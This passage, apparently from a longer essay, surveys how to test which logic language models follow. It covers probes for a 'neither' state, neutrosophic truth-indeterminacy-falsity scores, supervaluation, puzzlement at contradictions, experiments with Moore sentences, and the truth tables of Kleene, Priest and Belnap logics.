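The second prompt stated that both sentences are neither true nor false when only some of the group have the property. The average rose only because Yi 1.5 went from 1% to 56%. The average for the other six models fell from about 5% to 3%, and Llama 3.1 called both statements false in 99% of scenarios. Reasoning first also made collapse more common in most models, perhaps partly because they were instructed to consider whether "all, some, or none" of the group had the property. Listing the members helped four models recognise more gaps, but it made others less accurate on groups whose members were all alike.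 Llama's accuracy on these groups fell from 100% to 79%, and DeepSeek's fell from 95% to 62%.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The seven models tested are small, date from 2024 or earlier, and had at most 512 tokens for each answer. Yi's improvement shows that even a model this small can apply the rule in many cases once given it. A leading model might do so without being told, since its training data probably includes some of the linguistics, or it might have learned the same habit as the small ones. The standard labels for training models on inference are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", and none of them fits a statement that is still undecided when all the facts are known.

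### Looking for a third state inside a model

A model might distinguish more states internally than its answers reveal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for a third state besides true and false, using probes that read a model's internal state, like those of Schouten and colleagues. Most earlier probes for truth sorted statements into only those two classes.

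Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make three criticisms of these probes. First, the probes put truth and falsity at opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no separate place for statements on which the model has no information. Second, they learn from labels that reflect the real world, but the model may have learned something else or nothing at all. For instance, the city of Bissau may never have appeared in its training data. Third, most of the probes read the network's state only at the last token, often a full stop, although the information may be clearest at an earlier word.

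Their definition of the three classes uses probabilities. Let *K* be what the model has learned in training, and let ζ and ξ be two thresholds. Then A is

- true for the model if P(A | *K*) ≥ ζ,
- false for the model if P(not A | *K*) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both probabilities fall short.

By this definition, "neither" means that the model doesn't know. It is suspension by threshold and not a truth-value gap.

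Their own probe examines every token in a statement and picks out those with the strongest signal. It has separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and it combines their scores into three probabilities. A calibration step then produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. A set with several labels means the probe's classification is uncertain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Even versions of the two-way probes adapted to abstain when uncertain often confidently classed such statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, chose "false" too often. The new probe was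 more accurate than either approach, and it also did better on subjects outside its training data.

They also found that the directions for truth and falsity inside the models are not opposites. By one measure, the two directions span 1.93 dimensions, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 that they are unrelated. Pushing a model's internal state along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct words more than that of random words. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe and 0.41 for a more elaborate one.

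The criticism of the single line is less convincing than the measurements. In the middle of the line, A and "not A" each have a probability of one half, and with high thresholds such a statement counts as "neither" by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition. A single line fails only if a model represents having no information differently from having equally strong reasons on both sides. The measurements suggest a third signal, but every "neither" statement in the test contains invented names, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names rather than the model's lack of a view.

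The invented names also mix two of the reasons for suspending judgment. A reader who has never heard of Staakess might think it is a real place and look it up, while one who knows there is no such city is in the same position as someone discussing the King of France. Dies and colleagues, who used such names in their work on stable beliefs, describe the statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims, not as a direct test of what is missing from the training data.

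Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested two kinds of "neither" statements, those with invented names and those with names from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They placed 100 statements of one kind before a question and measured the share of true statements a model then stopped accepting. Across 21 open models, the median share for statements about cities was 51% to 53% after invented names and 17% to 27% after fictional ones. So statements with the same label can affect a model quite differently. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", but the study counts the last two together, so its figures don't show which answer replaced "true".

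### Separate scores for truth, falsity and indeterminacy

Some researchers ask a model for three scores instead of one verdict. Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic logic gives each statement a degree of truth *T*, indeterminacy *I* and falsity *F*. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they need not add up to 1. In principle, a model can then distinguish a statement it has no evidence about from one with strong evidence on both sides.

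In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older OpenAI models to give each of five statements three scores, and repeated this five times. The statements were a paradox ("This sentence is false"), an unknown fact (that the number of stars is even), a borderline case of "tall", a moral conflict about lying to save a life, and a forecast of rain in New York. In 66 of the 100 answers, the three scores added up to more than 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call this "hyper-truth" and see it as information that ordinary probabilities would suppress.

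The prompt encouraged this result, since it told the models that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at the same time. The comparison with chance is also wrong. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache assume a 50% chance that three random scores add up to more than 1. But the combinations that add up to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the cube of possible scores, so the chance is five in six, or about 83%. The models' scores added up to more than 1 only 66% of the time, which is less often than random scores would. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that the totals partly reflect compliance with the prompt, and that one statement of each kind is a very small sample.

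Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar experiment with models from five other companies. The three scores added up to more than 1 in 84% of answers, almost exactly as often as random scores would. The separate scores are more informative. For "This sentence is false", Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave *T* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *F* = 0.5 all five times, DeepSeek V3 gave 0.5 for all three, and Llama 4 Maverick gave 0, 1 and 0. Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave 0, 1 and 0 to both the paradox and the statement about the stars, so three scores, like a single label, can fail to show why a model suspends judgment.

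Mason then asked the models to list what they could not evaluate and why. Mistral mentioned self-reference for the paradox and the impossibility of counting the stars for the unknown fact. In all five models, the descriptions for these two statements shared less than 10% of their words. Low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because descriptions of any two different subjects would share few words, but the models also gave the right difficulties. Mason found that the special scores were unnecessary, since three of the models raised all the same main themes when he simply asked what made it difficult to decide whether a statement was true. Asking directly is probably the easiest way for a tester to find out why a model suspended judgment, though the explanation may not be the actual cause of the verdict.

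Measuring hedging inside a model is harder. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) used the middle layers of Qwen3.5-4B to estimate how likely the model was to say words of support ("true", "correct"), refutation ("false", "myth") or hedging ("perhaps", "unclear"). Hedging words were prominent when a user stated a false belief and the prompt ended with "the answer to whether … is". The sentence frame, rather than doubt, produced this hedging, since they found just as much when they put true beliefs into the same frame. Similar controls also undermined their two other initial findings.

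The difference between the scores for falsity and truth did survive:

*B* = log₁₀ *F* − log₁₀ *T*.

In one set of prompts, a second source either denied or confirmed a claim. The sign of *B* identified 18 of the 20 denials and 17 of the 20 confirmations. So the method could detect which way the model leaned, but it couldn't separate doubt from the effect of the wording. The result also doesn't depend on neutrosophic logic, because rescaling the three scores to add up to 1 would leave *B* unchanged, as Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues point out.

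In one control, Mason asked three models to score the compound statement "It is raining or it is not raining", along with "2 + 2 = 4" and "All bachelors are unmarried". The average indeterminacy was 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the five original statements. The models had no way to check the weather, but they treated the "or" statement as almost certain.

### Supervaluation

The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", is easy to accept about the weather, where either A or its negation is true and we don't know which. If A is neither true nor false, the law needs a different justification, and supervaluation offers one.

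*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) illustrates the idea with a court case from nineteenth-century New York. An inspector of fish oil had demanded a fee for inspecting whale oil, and the court had to decide whether whale oil is fish oil. In everyday speech at the time, "fish" could cover any sea creature, but in scientific use it excluded whales. If both uses are acceptable, a statement is true when it is true on both, false when it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

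| | "Fish" includes whales and dolphins | "Fish" excludes them | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale oil is fish oil | true | false | neither |
| Whale oil is not fish oil | false | true | neither |
| Whale oil is fish oil or it is not | true | true | true |
| Whale oil is fish oil and dolphins are fish | true | false | neither |
| Whale oil is fish oil and dolphins are not fish | false | false | false |

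The same method applies to vague words. A statement about a borderline case of "tall" is true under some acceptable ways of drawing the line and false under others, so it is neither true nor false. "He is tall or he is not tall" is true wherever we draw the line.

The last two rows of the table illustrate Quine's blind cell. Both join two undecided statements with "and", but one conjunction is neither true nor false and the other is false. If we record assent for "true", dissent for "false" and suspension for "neither", supervaluation reproduces all of Quine's verdict tables, including the blind cells. A speaker who knows some of the facts and assents only to what she is certain of also reproduces them. We therefore can't tell from a verdict table whether a speaker thinks a statement is neither true nor false or just doesn't know whether it is true or false.

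Some linguists explain the gap in "The patients improved" in a similar way, by saying that "the patients" can mean either "some of the patients" or "all of the patients". If only some of them improved, the statement is true on the first reading and false on the second. "The patients improved or they didn't" should then be true, as long as "the patients" has the same reading throughout and "didn't" negates the whole statement. If "they didn't" can mean only that none improved, the compound isn't true in this case. Nakshbandi and colleagues' items contain no "and" or "or" statements, but adding this one would help show which reading a model follows.

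Critics object that supervaluation can make an "or" statement true when neither of its components is. They argue that if a king is borderline bald, "The king is bald or he is not bald" should be neither true nor false, as it is in strong Kleene logic. Supervaluation also makes it true that there is an exact height at which people become tall, because every way of drawing the line puts it at some height, even though no particular height can truly be called the cutoff.

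List and colleagues defend supervaluation's special status, though not its truth, by treating each way of making a word precise as a voter. Majority voting, the obvious alternative, can produce contradictions. If one voter accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B, each is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". A tester who samples a model's answers repeatedly and records the most common one could get the same result, even if every sample came from a consistent set of views. A tester who counted only unanimous answers would record suspension of judgment on all three statements.

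List and colleagues prove that supervaluation is the only way of combining the voters that meets five conditions:

1. It works for every combination of classical voters.
2. Whatever follows from true statements is also true.
3. If the voters agree on everything, their shared view is the result.
4. The result for a statement depends only on the votes on that statement.
5. Every voter can sometimes make a difference.

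If we also require every statement to be either true or false, no method meets all the conditions. If we drop the fifth condition, some methods meet the rest, but in each of them a single voter always decides the result. List and colleagues connect this outcome with the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defends. The theory says that "tall" has one correct cutoff and that we don't know where it is. If so, a man of medium height is either tall or not tall, and "I don't know" is a better answer from a model than "neither true nor false".

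## Puzzlement at contradictions and absurd statements

Someone who answers "I don't know" or "neither true nor false" has at least understood what the statement would mean. Sometimes a listener doesn't understand even that. If a friend says "My sister is in Rome and she isn't in Rome", you will probably ask what he means rather than reply "No, that's false" or "I'm not sure". Your question shows that you can't yet see what there is to agree or disagree with, whereas a verdict would show how you judge the statement.

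Several philosophers have used reactions such as puzzlement to separate false statements from those that make no sense. One can build a test of a speaker's logic from their remarks, though philosophers don't seem to have an established test under the name of puzzlement.

### Bewilderment as evidence

In 1953 Quine used such reactions to define the task of a grammarian, who wants to describe all the sequences of sounds that belong to a language, including the countless ones that nobody will ever utter. Quine proposed that a sequence belongs if someone could utter it without "reactions suggesting bizarreness of idiom", but admitted that this test would need refining. The test also marks the limits of a language, not of a logic, since "My sister is in Rome and she isn't in Rome" is good English, even though it would be bizarre for anyone to say it.

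By 1960 Quine had connected bewilderment with logic. Some sentences, such as "No unmarried man is married", feel true whatever the facts are. He suggested that we get this feeling when we can't think what a person who denied the sentence could be talking about, so the denial affects us rather like a sentence in a foreign language. Denying a law of logic is bewildering for a further reason. We learn "and" and "not" only from sentences that contain them, so a person who rejects a law about them disrupts the pattern we rely on to understand everything else she says with those words. Quine thought the bewilderment could build up gradually, and he warned against using it to divide all truths into truths of language and truths about the world.

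His later maxim, "save the obvious", relied on the opposite reaction. By "obvious" he meant only that speakers assent without hesitation. Hesitation also comes in degrees, so neither reaction sharply separates the laws of logic from everything else.

Grice and Strawson (1956) came closer to a procedure in *In Defense of a Dogma*. To defend the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact against Quine, they imagined two conversations about a neighbour's three-year-old child.

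In one, a man says the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. We assume he means the child is very bright. He insists he means it literally, and we reply that we don't believe him. If the child then explained the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit he was right.

In the other conversation, a man says the child is an adult. Perhaps he means that the child is unusually sensible, or has a condition that made him fully developed at three. The man rejects both suggestions and says the child is just an adult. We then say that we don't understand him, and suspect that he doesn't know what some of his words mean. Whatever creature he showed us, we wouldn't conclude that he had been literally right, but at most that we now saw what he had meant.

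In this conversation, the listener is baffled only after the speaker has turned down every charitable reading. Grice and Strawson remark that a very cautious person could prepare for the chance that the first man was right, but would have no idea what to prepare for in the second case. So one can check whether a listener is really baffled, because a baffled listener should be unable to say what it would be like to find the statement true.

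The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* adds that the two sentences illustrate two ways of changing one's mind. We could come to accept the first by finding that we were wrong about the child, but the second only by changing our concept of an adult. Quine describes this kind of conceptual change from the listener's side when he charges that a deviant logician "changes the subject".

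Samuel Dishaw argues that puzzlement is the opposite of understanding and not merely its absence. A person who has never thought about tides doesn't understand them, but isn't puzzled by them either. On this view, we learn more from a puzzled reply than from a blank one, because a speaker can fail to understand a statement without finding anything wrong with it.

### What each reaction would show

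A tester could present five kinds of odd sentence and record whether the speaker assents to each one, denies it, suspends judgment or is baffled. Assent is the easiest of these responses to interpret.

| Sentence | Denial suggests that the speaker | Suspension suggests that the speaker | Bafflement suggests that the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: "It is raining and it is not raining" | applies the law of non-contradiction | has not applied the law | cannot see what anyone could mean by it |
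| Category mistake: "The number seven is asleep" | counts it as false | has misread it, since there is nothing to find out | counts it as meaningless |
| False presupposition: "The King of France is bald" | sides with Russell | sees a gap, or thinks France may have a king | objects to what the sentence takes for granted |
| Liar sentence: "This sentence is false" | has not followed the answer through | may see a gap | may have found that neither answer is stable |
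| Moore sentence: "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" | thinks it is dry, or mistakes it for a contradiction | doesn't know the weather or the person's beliefs | objects to anyone's asserting it |

Denial and bafflement in the first row do not indicate different logics. A classical logician can calmly call a contradiction false, and mathematicians derive contradictions to refute assumptions. Bafflement is more useful for interpreting a suspended verdict. The speaker in Berger's example who suspends on "S and not S" obeys Quine's tables. If he suspends because he hasn't looked in the attic, he is treating the contradiction as an ordinary open question. But he has noticed what is wrong with it if he asks how there could both be a mouse there and not be one, although the table would record the same verdict in both cases.

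Following Quine's remark about denials, a tester can also describe a person who will not accept a logical law and see how the model reacts. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether the 9:15 train has left, and says she also doesn't know whether "The train has left or it has not left" is true. A classical speaker should wonder what Ana is still in doubt about. An intuitionist would be less surprised if Ana said the same about an unproved mathematical statement, so this reaction might distinguish two speakers whose verdicts on the law fall into the same blind cell.

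Category mistakes join two things that don't belong together, such as numbers and sleep. Philosophers disagree about whether they are false or meaningless, and a speaker's reaction to the negation helps show which view the speaker holds. Someone who thinks "The number seven is asleep" is false should accept that the number seven is not asleep, while someone who thinks it is meaningless should be equally baffled by the negation.

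Compound statements can show whether a speaker is baffled or only suspending judgment. A speaker who suspended judgment on the first part of "The number seven is asleep or Paris is in France" would still accept the whole, because Quine's table has speakers accept an "or" statement when they accept either part. But a speaker who found the first part meaningless might reject the whole as meaningless too, just as one nonsense word can make a sentence meaningless. A tester who recorded all bafflement as suspension would then think that the speaker had violated the table for "or".

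The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is easy to read, and asking what the speaker meant by it doesn't help. If it is true, then it is false, as it says, and if it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Someone who replies that it is neither true nor false avoids both steps, but a tester can then offer "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says. Some paraconsistent logicians conclude that liar sentences are both true and false. Unlike most people, they would not be baffled by the statement that the liar sentence is true and also false.

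### Unease about the King of France

Some sentences with false presuppositions produce a milder unease. The linguist Kai von Fintel marks these with #, because people feel squeamish about calling them true or false. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* recounts Strawson's observation that "The King of France is bald" seems impossible to evaluate, whereas "The King of France is behind that door" seems false.

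Strawson thought the unease arises only when a sentence is about the missing king. If someone says that the King of France visited an exhibition yesterday, we may take the sentence to be about the exhibition and call it false. But Holton (2005) points to "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which is about the king and still seems false if we can see that the chair is empty. According to Holton, von Fintel's idea is that we call such a sentence false if we would still call it false after coming to believe that France had a king. With that belief, we would still see that the chair was empty, but we wouldn't know whether "The King of France is bald" was true.

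If von Fintel is right, the reaction depends on what else the speaker knows as well as on her logic. A model that rejects the sentence about the chair and objects to the one about baldness may be applying the same rule to both. To study the unease, a tester should choose sentences that the model has no separate reason to reject.

A plain "no" can also mislead. In an example from *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, denying that you are going to pick up your guru at the airport does not deny that you have a guru. Similarly, a model that answers "no" when asked whether the King of France is bald seems to imply that France has a king, although it may have learned that there isn't one. The answer format should therefore allow the answer that there is no king.

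### Contradictions that people accept

People sometimes accept contradictions, so a model's acceptance of one may not be a sign of confusion. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley calls a sentence such as "Jackie is rich and Jackie isn't rich" a "borderline contradiction" when Jackie is a borderline case of "rich". Ripley's experiments included the description "The circle both is and isn't near the square" and a version that spelled out both halves in full. People accept some descriptions of this kind, but they like "neither near nor not near" much better.

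In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier take the results of such experiments, including their own, as support for truth-value gaps. Bonini and colleagues had earlier taken similar results as support for an epistemic theory of vagueness. Alxatib and Pelletier want to combine supervaluation with its mirror image, subvaluation, on which a statement is true if at least one acceptable way of drawing the line makes it true.

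Subvaluation makes both "He is tall" and "He is not tall" true of a man of middling height. But it doesn't by itself make "He is tall and not tall" true, because no single cutoff for "tall" makes both halves true. Anyone who accepts the whole sentence must be doing something more, such as using a different cutoff for each half.

Another theory gives vague words a strict and a tolerant meaning. In the strict sense, "tall" applies only to people who are clearly tall, while in the tolerant sense it applies to everyone except people who are clearly not tall. The man of middling height is then both tall and not tall in the tolerant sense, and neither in the strict sense. If people favour the strict sense when both are available, that would explain why they prefer "neither".

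On both explanations, people can agree that a man is "tall and not tall" without accepting that he is both in the same sense. People can also use contradictions this way when there is no borderline case. "Janice is smart, but she isn't smart" might mean that she is good at exams and hopeless with people. A model that accepts "tall and not tall" of a man of middling height is answering as many people do, so a tester who wants to know whether it accepts contradictions should use statements with sharp limits, such as ones about whether a number is even.

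### Moore's paradox in twelve models

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Yet both halves can be true, since people forget where they have been. The absurdity disappears if someone else says of Moore that he went but doesn't believe it. Moore's explanation was that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it, so the first half of the sentence conveys a belief that the second half denies.

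A contradiction cannot be true, whoever states it. Moore sentences are therefore a good control, because a model that rejected only odd assertions would reject both, while a model that also followed the logic would classify only the Moore sentence as something that could be true.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models, eleven of them open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families and the other Claude Haiku 5.5. They chose 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings:

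- "but I don't believe that" (the Moore sentence)
- "but that's okay" (a coherent sentence)
- "but it isn't" (a contradiction)

Zheng and colleagues asked the models to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and to say whether what she said made sense. They worded the question in five ways and ran the models with reasoning on and off.

Every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moore sentence less often, and the contradiction least often. People give the same ranking. Reasoning made every family accept the Moore sentence less often, but Gemma and K2 still accepted it about half the time, while Qwen and Haiku rejected it.

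The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. To check, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half or put other material between the halves. No model family accepted the new versions more often than the original, although a few individual models did for some versions.

They also put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks each student to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". The sentence makes sense here because Robin isn't vouching for what she reads. A control sentence, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", was set in the same classroom but was not on the worksheet.

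| Change in acceptance when Robin is reading aloud | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore sentence, read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Moore sentence, not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |
| Coherent sentence | +6 points | +15 points |

The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing with the words, not just to the words or the classroom. The effect was clearer when the models used reasoning, because without it they found every kind of sentence somewhat more acceptable in the classroom.

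### Whether the models worked it out

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgments by reasoning about Robin. They described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was really asserting anything. In one set of questions, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In another, they were told which sentence Robin had said and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only the situations in which she thinks a speaker might say the sentence.

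Most of the models failed this test. One situation was like that of a visitor to a glass skywalk who has seen the safety inspections but can't shake off the feeling that the glass will break. Most models predicted that she would say the skywalk was not safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when told that someone had said this Moore sentence, they named the same situation as a possible source. When they used reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their answers about what speakers would say had ruled out.

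This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. In the second set of questions, Robin has said the sentence, so a listener has to put her somewhere, and the skywalk is a sensible guess even for someone who wouldn't expect to hear the sentence there. The scoring also weakens the evidence. Zheng and colleagues turned the twelve ratings into shares of 100% and counted a situation as possible if its share was clearly above a cut-off, which ranged from 4% to 15% depending on the model. A listener who had no idea and rated every situation equally would give each one 8.3%, which, for a model with a low cut-off, would count as accepting all twelve.

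The models' written reasoning more directly supports the view that they were recalling a rule. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues had another model sort 1,741 texts by the steps they contained.

| How the reasoning reached its answer | No context | Feeling against evidence | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the paradox or a rule about assertion, then answered no | 70% | 11% | 6% |
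| Found another reading of the sentence, then answered yes | 17% | 73% | 83% |
| Checked that the halves were compatible, then answered yes | 13% | 16% | 9% |

None of the texts contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They also acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But a model that applies the rule correctly to reworded sentences, and sets it aside when Robin is only reading, has learned more than a memorised phrase.

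### Charity and borrowed bafflement

A model can hide its puzzlement by interpreting an odd sentence as something sensible. Training for helpfulness probably encourages this, because users who type odd sentences usually do mean something. In one text printed by Zheng and colleagues, a K2 model notices the tension in the Moore sentence, then accepts it as an expression of surprise, like "It's raining, but I don't believe it". This reading is reasonable, but it makes the model's "yes" a verdict on a different statement. If the model similarly took "It is raining and it is not raining" to describe a light drizzle, its "yes" would not be evidence about whether it follows the law of non-contradiction.

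People also accept statements without understanding them, so a speaker who readily agrees with a statement may not have found any meaning in it. The American businessman Eben Byers, for example, drank about 1,400 bottles of radium water over two years after he and others had accepted impressive-sounding claims from apparent experts.

A model can also express bafflement without being baffled. It may have learned to write "That doesn't make sense" wherever a philosophy textbook would. Haiku cited the rule about assertion every time it reasoned about the situation in which Robin's feelings went against her evidence, and it rejected the sentence in about half of those cases. Zheng and colleagues count the sentence as acceptable there, so they regard the rejections as stubbornness. But a philosopher who held that we should assert only what we believe would also reject it, so Haiku's rejections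 may have been a considered view. Either way, Haiku could explain exactly what was wrong with the sentence, so its rejections don't show a failure to understand it.

People do something similar for social reasons. beSpacific's *Dismissive Incomprehension* describes an analysis of speakers who claim not to understand someone in order to undermine them. For example, a colleague who says "I have no idea what you're talking about" in a meeting may have understood everything. A chatbot presumably doesn't have this motive, but it may have learned the phrase from people who used it this way.

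Grice and Strawson's two imagined conversations suggest a way to check for both problems. The tester states in the opening message that the speaker means every word literally, in its usual sense and about a single moment, which rules out most charitable readings without arguing with the model. The tester then asks the model to interpret the statement in free text and describe what one would expect to see if it were true. The model should be able to describe evidence that the child understands the theory of types, however unlikely it rates that claim, but should have none to describe for the claims that the child is an adult or that the sister is and isn't in Rome.

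A model that says "I don't understand" to both improbable and absurd statements is probably reacting to strangeness or to the speaker's insistence. If it calls the contradiction nonsense but then describes a sister who lives in Rome and is away for the week, it has found a consistent reading. A model could also have learned this pattern from philosophy texts, so the statements should be new, and the improbable and absurd versions should match as closely as possible in length and vocabulary.

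## Which logic fits a model's verdicts

After recording a model's verdicts and separating bafflement from uncertainty, a tester can compare the verdicts with those that a speaker following a particular logic would give. Truth tables define most of the well-known candidate logics, which differ mainly in how they handle a statement that isn't simply true or false.

### The candidates and their tables

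A logic of this kind consists of tables that give the value of a compound statement from the values of its components, and a list of the values that are good enough for assertion, which logicians call "designated". An argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do.

Classical logic has the values 1 for true and 0 for false, and only 1 is accepted. Marcos and colleagues write its tables as arithmetic:

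not A = 1 − A, A and B = min(A, B), A or B = max(A, B).

Strong Kleene logic keeps these formulas and adds a third value, ½. The mathematician Stephen Kleene introduced it in 1938 for calculations that may never produce a result, so he read ½ as "undefined". A statement counts as accepted only if its value is 1.

The philosopher Graham Priest developed the Logic of Paradox in 1979 for sentences such as the liar. It has the same tables as strong Kleene logic. Priest read ½ as "both true and false". A statement that is both is at least true, so he accepted ½ as well as 1.

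Weak Kleene logic treats the third value as nonsense, and one nonsensical component makes the whole compound nonsensical. In Dmitri Bochvar's 1938 version, only 1 is accepted. In all three logics, "not" leaves ½ unchanged, and the tables for "and" and "or" differ from the classical ones only where a component is ½.

| Values of A and B | "A and B", strong Kleene and Logic of Paradox | "A or B", strong Kleene and Logic of Paradox | "A and B", weak Kleene | "A or B", weak Kleene |
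|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| ½ and ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ and 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Nuel Belnap wanted a logic for a computer that collects information from several people, who may leave things out or contradict one another. Each statement has one of four values, depending on what people have reported: "true", "false", "both" or "neither". "A and B" counts as true if both parts have been reported true, and as false if at least one part has been reported false. "A or B" counts as true if at least one part has been reported true, and as false if both have been reported false. "Not" swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. The accepted values are "true" and "both".

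| A and B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
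| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

The odd entry in Belnap's table for "and" is the one where "both" joined with "neither" gives "false". Suppose the computer has been told that a shop is open and also that it is closed, but nothing about whether it sells stamps. "The shop is open and sells stamps" counts as false because the computer has been told that the shop is closed. It doesn't also count as true, because nobody has told the computer that the shop sells stamps. Deleting "both" from Belnap's tables gives strong Kleene logic, and deleting "neither" gives the Logic of Paradox.

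### Filling Quine's blind cells

Quine's verdict tables match the strong Kleene tables except when someone suspends on both components of a compound. If assent is 1, suspension is ½ and dissent is 0, "A and B" gets the lower of its components' values and "A or B" gets the higher. For example, someone who assents to A and suspends on B must suspend on "A and B", since min(1, ½) = ½, and assent to "A or B", since max(1, ½) = 1. When she suspends on both components, Quine allows more than one verdict on the compound. If she always suspends on the compound too, she follows the strong Kleene tables exactly.

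She could also fill the blind cells with Quine's other options, dissent for "and" and assent for "or". The formulas would then be

A and B = max(0, A + B − 1), A or B = min(1, A + B).

These belong to a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz began to develop around 1920. A speaker who used them would accept "It is a mouse or it is not a mouse" even if she had no idea what the animal was. Unfortunately, she would also accept "It is a mouse or it is a mouse", because ½ + ½ = 1. A strong Kleene speaker would sensibly suspend judgment on the repetition, but she would also suspend judgment on the first sentence, which is an instance of the law of excluded middle.

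Each compound joins two suspended components, so a three-valued table must give both compounds the same verdict. An ordinary classical speaker, however, accepts the first and suspends on the second, so no way of filling the cells avoids both problems. If a model's verdicts in the blind cells depend on how the components are related, then none of the three-valued tables fits the model, but both supervaluation and classical logic combined with ignorance do.

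### Statements that separate the logics

To predict verdicts from values, we assume that a speaker assents to a statement if its value is accepted, dissents if only its negation has an accepted value, and suspends judgment if neither does. The table below gives the resulting verdicts on compounds built from a statement A with the value ½ and a plainly true statement B. For the classical speaker, A is a statement whose truth value she doesn't know, and for the intuitionist it is one that nobody has proved or refuted.

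| Speaker's logic | A | A or not A | not (A or not A) | A and not A | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | suspend | assent | dissent | dissent | assent |
| Intuitionistic | suspend | suspend | dissent | dissent | assent |
| Strong Kleene | suspend | suspend | suspend | suspend | assent |
| Weak Kleene | suspend | suspend | suspend | suspend | suspend |
| Logic of Paradox | assent | assent | assent | assent | assent |

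A speaker who follows Belnap's logic gives the strong Kleene verdicts when A is "neither" and the Logic of Paradox verdicts when A is "both".

The most useful pair of statements to test is "A or not A" and its negation. A classical speaker accepts the first and denies the second. An intuitionist suspends judgment on the first and denies the second, Kleene speakers suspend judgment on both, and a Logic of Paradox speaker accepts both. The tester needs "A or B" to separate the two Kleene logics. Belnap's logic differs from the others when one component has conflicting evidence and the other has none, since the speaker should then deny the "and" statement and accept the "or" statement.

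Existing results cover only a few of these cells. The models Mason tested treated "It is raining or it is not raining" as almost certain, which fits the classical row. The small models that labeled both "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" false fit none of the rows, probably because they did not treat the second sentence as the negation of the first.

Strong Kleene logic and the Logic of Paradox are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. They have the same truth tables and differ only in whether a statement with the middle value can be asserted, so both fit equally well if a model rates A, "not A" and all their compounds as "in between". Using the labels "neither" and "both" may not help, since the models that Ling and colleagues tested used almost any third label to hedge.

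A list of accepted laws won't always distinguish two logics. The Logic of Paradox has the same laws as classical logic, as Marcos and colleagues note, and differs only in which arguments are valid. It treats ½ as an accepted value, so if A has the value ½ and B is false, "A or B" and "not A" are both accepted but B is not. A model could therefore accept every classical law and still not infer B from "A or B" and "not A". In strong Kleene logic, where ½ is not an accepted value, this argument is valid but there are no laws, because giving every simple statement the value ½ gives every compound that value. Berger's speaker who suspends on everything makes this assignment.

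A tester could look for such refusals by giving a model contradictory information, such as the two web pages about the café's Monday opening, and asking whether the Moon is made of cheese. A refusal would be weak evidence for the Logic of Paradox, because a classical reasoner would decide that one of the pages was wrong and refuse too.

### Why no finite table gives intuitionistic logic

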